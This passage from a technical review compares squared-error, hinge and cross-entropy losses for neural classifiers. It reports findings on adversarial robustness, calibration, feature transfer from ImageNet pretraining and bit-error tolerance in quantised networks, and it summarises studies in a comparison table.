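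Margins should matter more directly for robustness to adversarial attacks, which change every pixel of an image slightly in order to change the prediction. A network that keeps its images far from the decision boundary should resist them. Under a standard attack that follows the network's gradient and changes each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, the squared-error networks kept 30.5% and 37.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.8% and 1.0% for cross-entropy. Most of this advantage disappeared under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, which left the squared-error networks with 4.1% and 5.4% and the cross-entropy networks with 2.7% and 0.3%. The gradient attack probably overstates the robustness of squared-error networks because it works poorly on them.

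The more convincing result comes from adversarial training, in which the training set includes attacked images. Under AutoAttack, the 18-layer network kept 40.5% accuracy when trained with squared error and 37.1% with cross-entropy. When training used a more thorough attack, the figures were 44.8% and 41.9%. Accuracy on ordinary images was no worse with squared error.

Hu and colleagues also prove that a network trained with squared error can have a guaranteed margin without a margin loss. If a gap separates the two classes and a very wide network with one hidden layer trains on enough examples, its decision boundary almost certainly stays at least a fixed distance from every possible input. The theorem applies to networks that behave almost like linear models during training, and it doesn't give the distance.

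Networks trained with squared error were clearly better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. A calibrated network is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.0 percentage point with squared error and 2.8 with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 6.8 and 9.4. The experiment did not include the hinge loss, but its ideal score doesn't reveal the class probability, so there is no similar reason to expect good calibration from it.

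### Features for other tasks

The pretraining loss also matters to anyone with few labels who uses features from a large pretrained network. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet with nine objectives, tuning each and running it eight times. Squared error, in the rescaled form that Hui and Belkin used, reached 77.2% accuracy, not significantly different from the 77.0% for softmax cross-entropy. The other seven objectives, all variations on cross-entropy, were significantly better than plain cross-entropy, by up to 0.9 percentage points.

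They then froze the features and trained a logistic classifier on them for eight other image datasets. The features from plain cross-entropy did best on most of these, and those from squared error did much worse. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| New task | Pretrained with cross-entropy | Pretrained with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 74.6 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9 | 56.3 |
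| Bird species | 55.4 | 21.8 |
| Car models | 60.3 | 15.3 |
| Pet breeds | 92.0 | 84.7 |

When Kornblith and colleagues instead retrained the whole network on each new task, the gap almost vanished, with averages of 86.2% for cross-entropy and 85.6% for squared error. The choice of loss had mainly affected the last few layers, which retraining could correct.

The objectives that improved on plain cross-entropy pushed the ImageNet classes further apart in the last hidden layer and made the images within each class more alike. The proposed explanation is that this helps on ImageNet but discards differences between images that a new task may need. Max-margin training also separates classes, so its features could transfer poorly for the same reason, although Kornblith and colleagues tested neither the hinge loss nor losses with an explicit margin. These results don't count against training a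 small classifier on pretrained features with squared error, because here squared error was the loss for pretraining.

### Who compared what

| Comparison | Models | Losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifkin and colleagues | Linear and kernel | Hinge, squared error | Near-tie at every training-set size |
| Que and Belkin | Kernel | Hinge, squared error | Squared error ahead on most tasks |
| Tang | Small networks | Squared hinge, cross-entropy | Squared hinge ahead on three datasets |
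| Golik and colleagues | Speech and handwriting networks | Squared error after softmax, cross-entropy | Cross-entropy ahead from random weights |
| Janocha and Czarnecki | Small networks | Twelve, including hinge, squared hinge, squared error and cross-entropy | Squared hinge strongest, squared error similar on CIFAR-10 |
| Hui and Belkin | Ten full-size architectures | Squared error, cross-entropy | Squared error equal or better on 22 of 28 tasks |
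| Kornblith and colleagues | Residual networks on ImageNet | Squared error, eight kinds of cross-entropy | Tie with plain cross-entropy, but worse frozen features |
| Hu and colleagues | Residual networks | Squared error, cross-entropy | Mixed accuracy, better calibration for squared error |
| Dräger and Dunkelau | Small networks | Squared error after softmax, cross-entropy, two others | Squared error failed on the two hardest datasets |
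| *MCEL* | Quantised networks | Modified hinge, cross-entropy | Hinge much less accurate, or failed to converge |

Among the neural comparisons in the table, only Janocha and Czarnecki's tests a hinge loss and squared error in the same network. The few-label studies add a handful more, such as the comparison of MetaOptNet's two heads. Tang and Hui and Belkin both use cross-entropy as a baseline, but combining their results doesn't make up for the shortage of direct comparisons. On CIFAR-10, Tang's squared hinge loss beat cross-entropy by 2.1 points, and Hui and Belkin's squared error trailed it by 0.4. However, the cross-entropy error was 14% in Tang's network and 3.7% in Hui and Belkin's, so the gain from the squared hinge loss may not hold in a stronger network.

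### Evidence from 2026 and current practice

Work from 2026 bears only indirectly on the comparison between squared error and the hinge loss. *Resource-Efficient Gesture Recognition through Convexified Attention* uses both losses in one model, but its task was too easy to separate them. The paper uses them because both are convex in the model's weights, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Cross-entropy is also convex in that model, because the scores are linear in the weights, although the paper excludes it as non-convex. Poli and Yilmaz trained their neural networks only with cross-entropy, so they compared squared error with the hinge loss only in linear classifiers.

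*MCEL* reports that a modified hinge loss failed in quantised networks, in research on chips that save energy by allowing occasional flipped bits in memory. Networks tolerate these errors better when the highest score is well above the second highest, so a margin loss is an obvious candidate. *MCEL* attributes the failure to structural differences from networks with one-bit weights, such as ReLU units instead of on-off ones and weights with many levels instead of two, but gives no figures and doesn't test that explanation. It adds a margin to cross-entropy instead, which improved accuracy by up to 15% when 1% of the bits were wrong, in tests on four image datasets with weights of one to eight bits.

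Most margin losses now used to train neural networks are modified forms of cross-entropy. Face recognition systems, for example, often lower the correct class's score by a margin before the softmax, which forces the network to separate faces more widely. Plain cross-entropy is still the usual choice for classification, as *Mathematics of Data Science* confirms, and language models also use it to predict the next piece of text.

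This is partly due to custom. When Hui and Belkin surveyed the field in 2020, cross-entropy was the default for classification in widely used software for language, speech and images, and the only loss that popular textbooks discussed for training neural classifiers. They compare this to the dominance of the hinge loss in the era of support vector machines, when most people preferred the hinge loss to squared error despite mixed experimental evidence.
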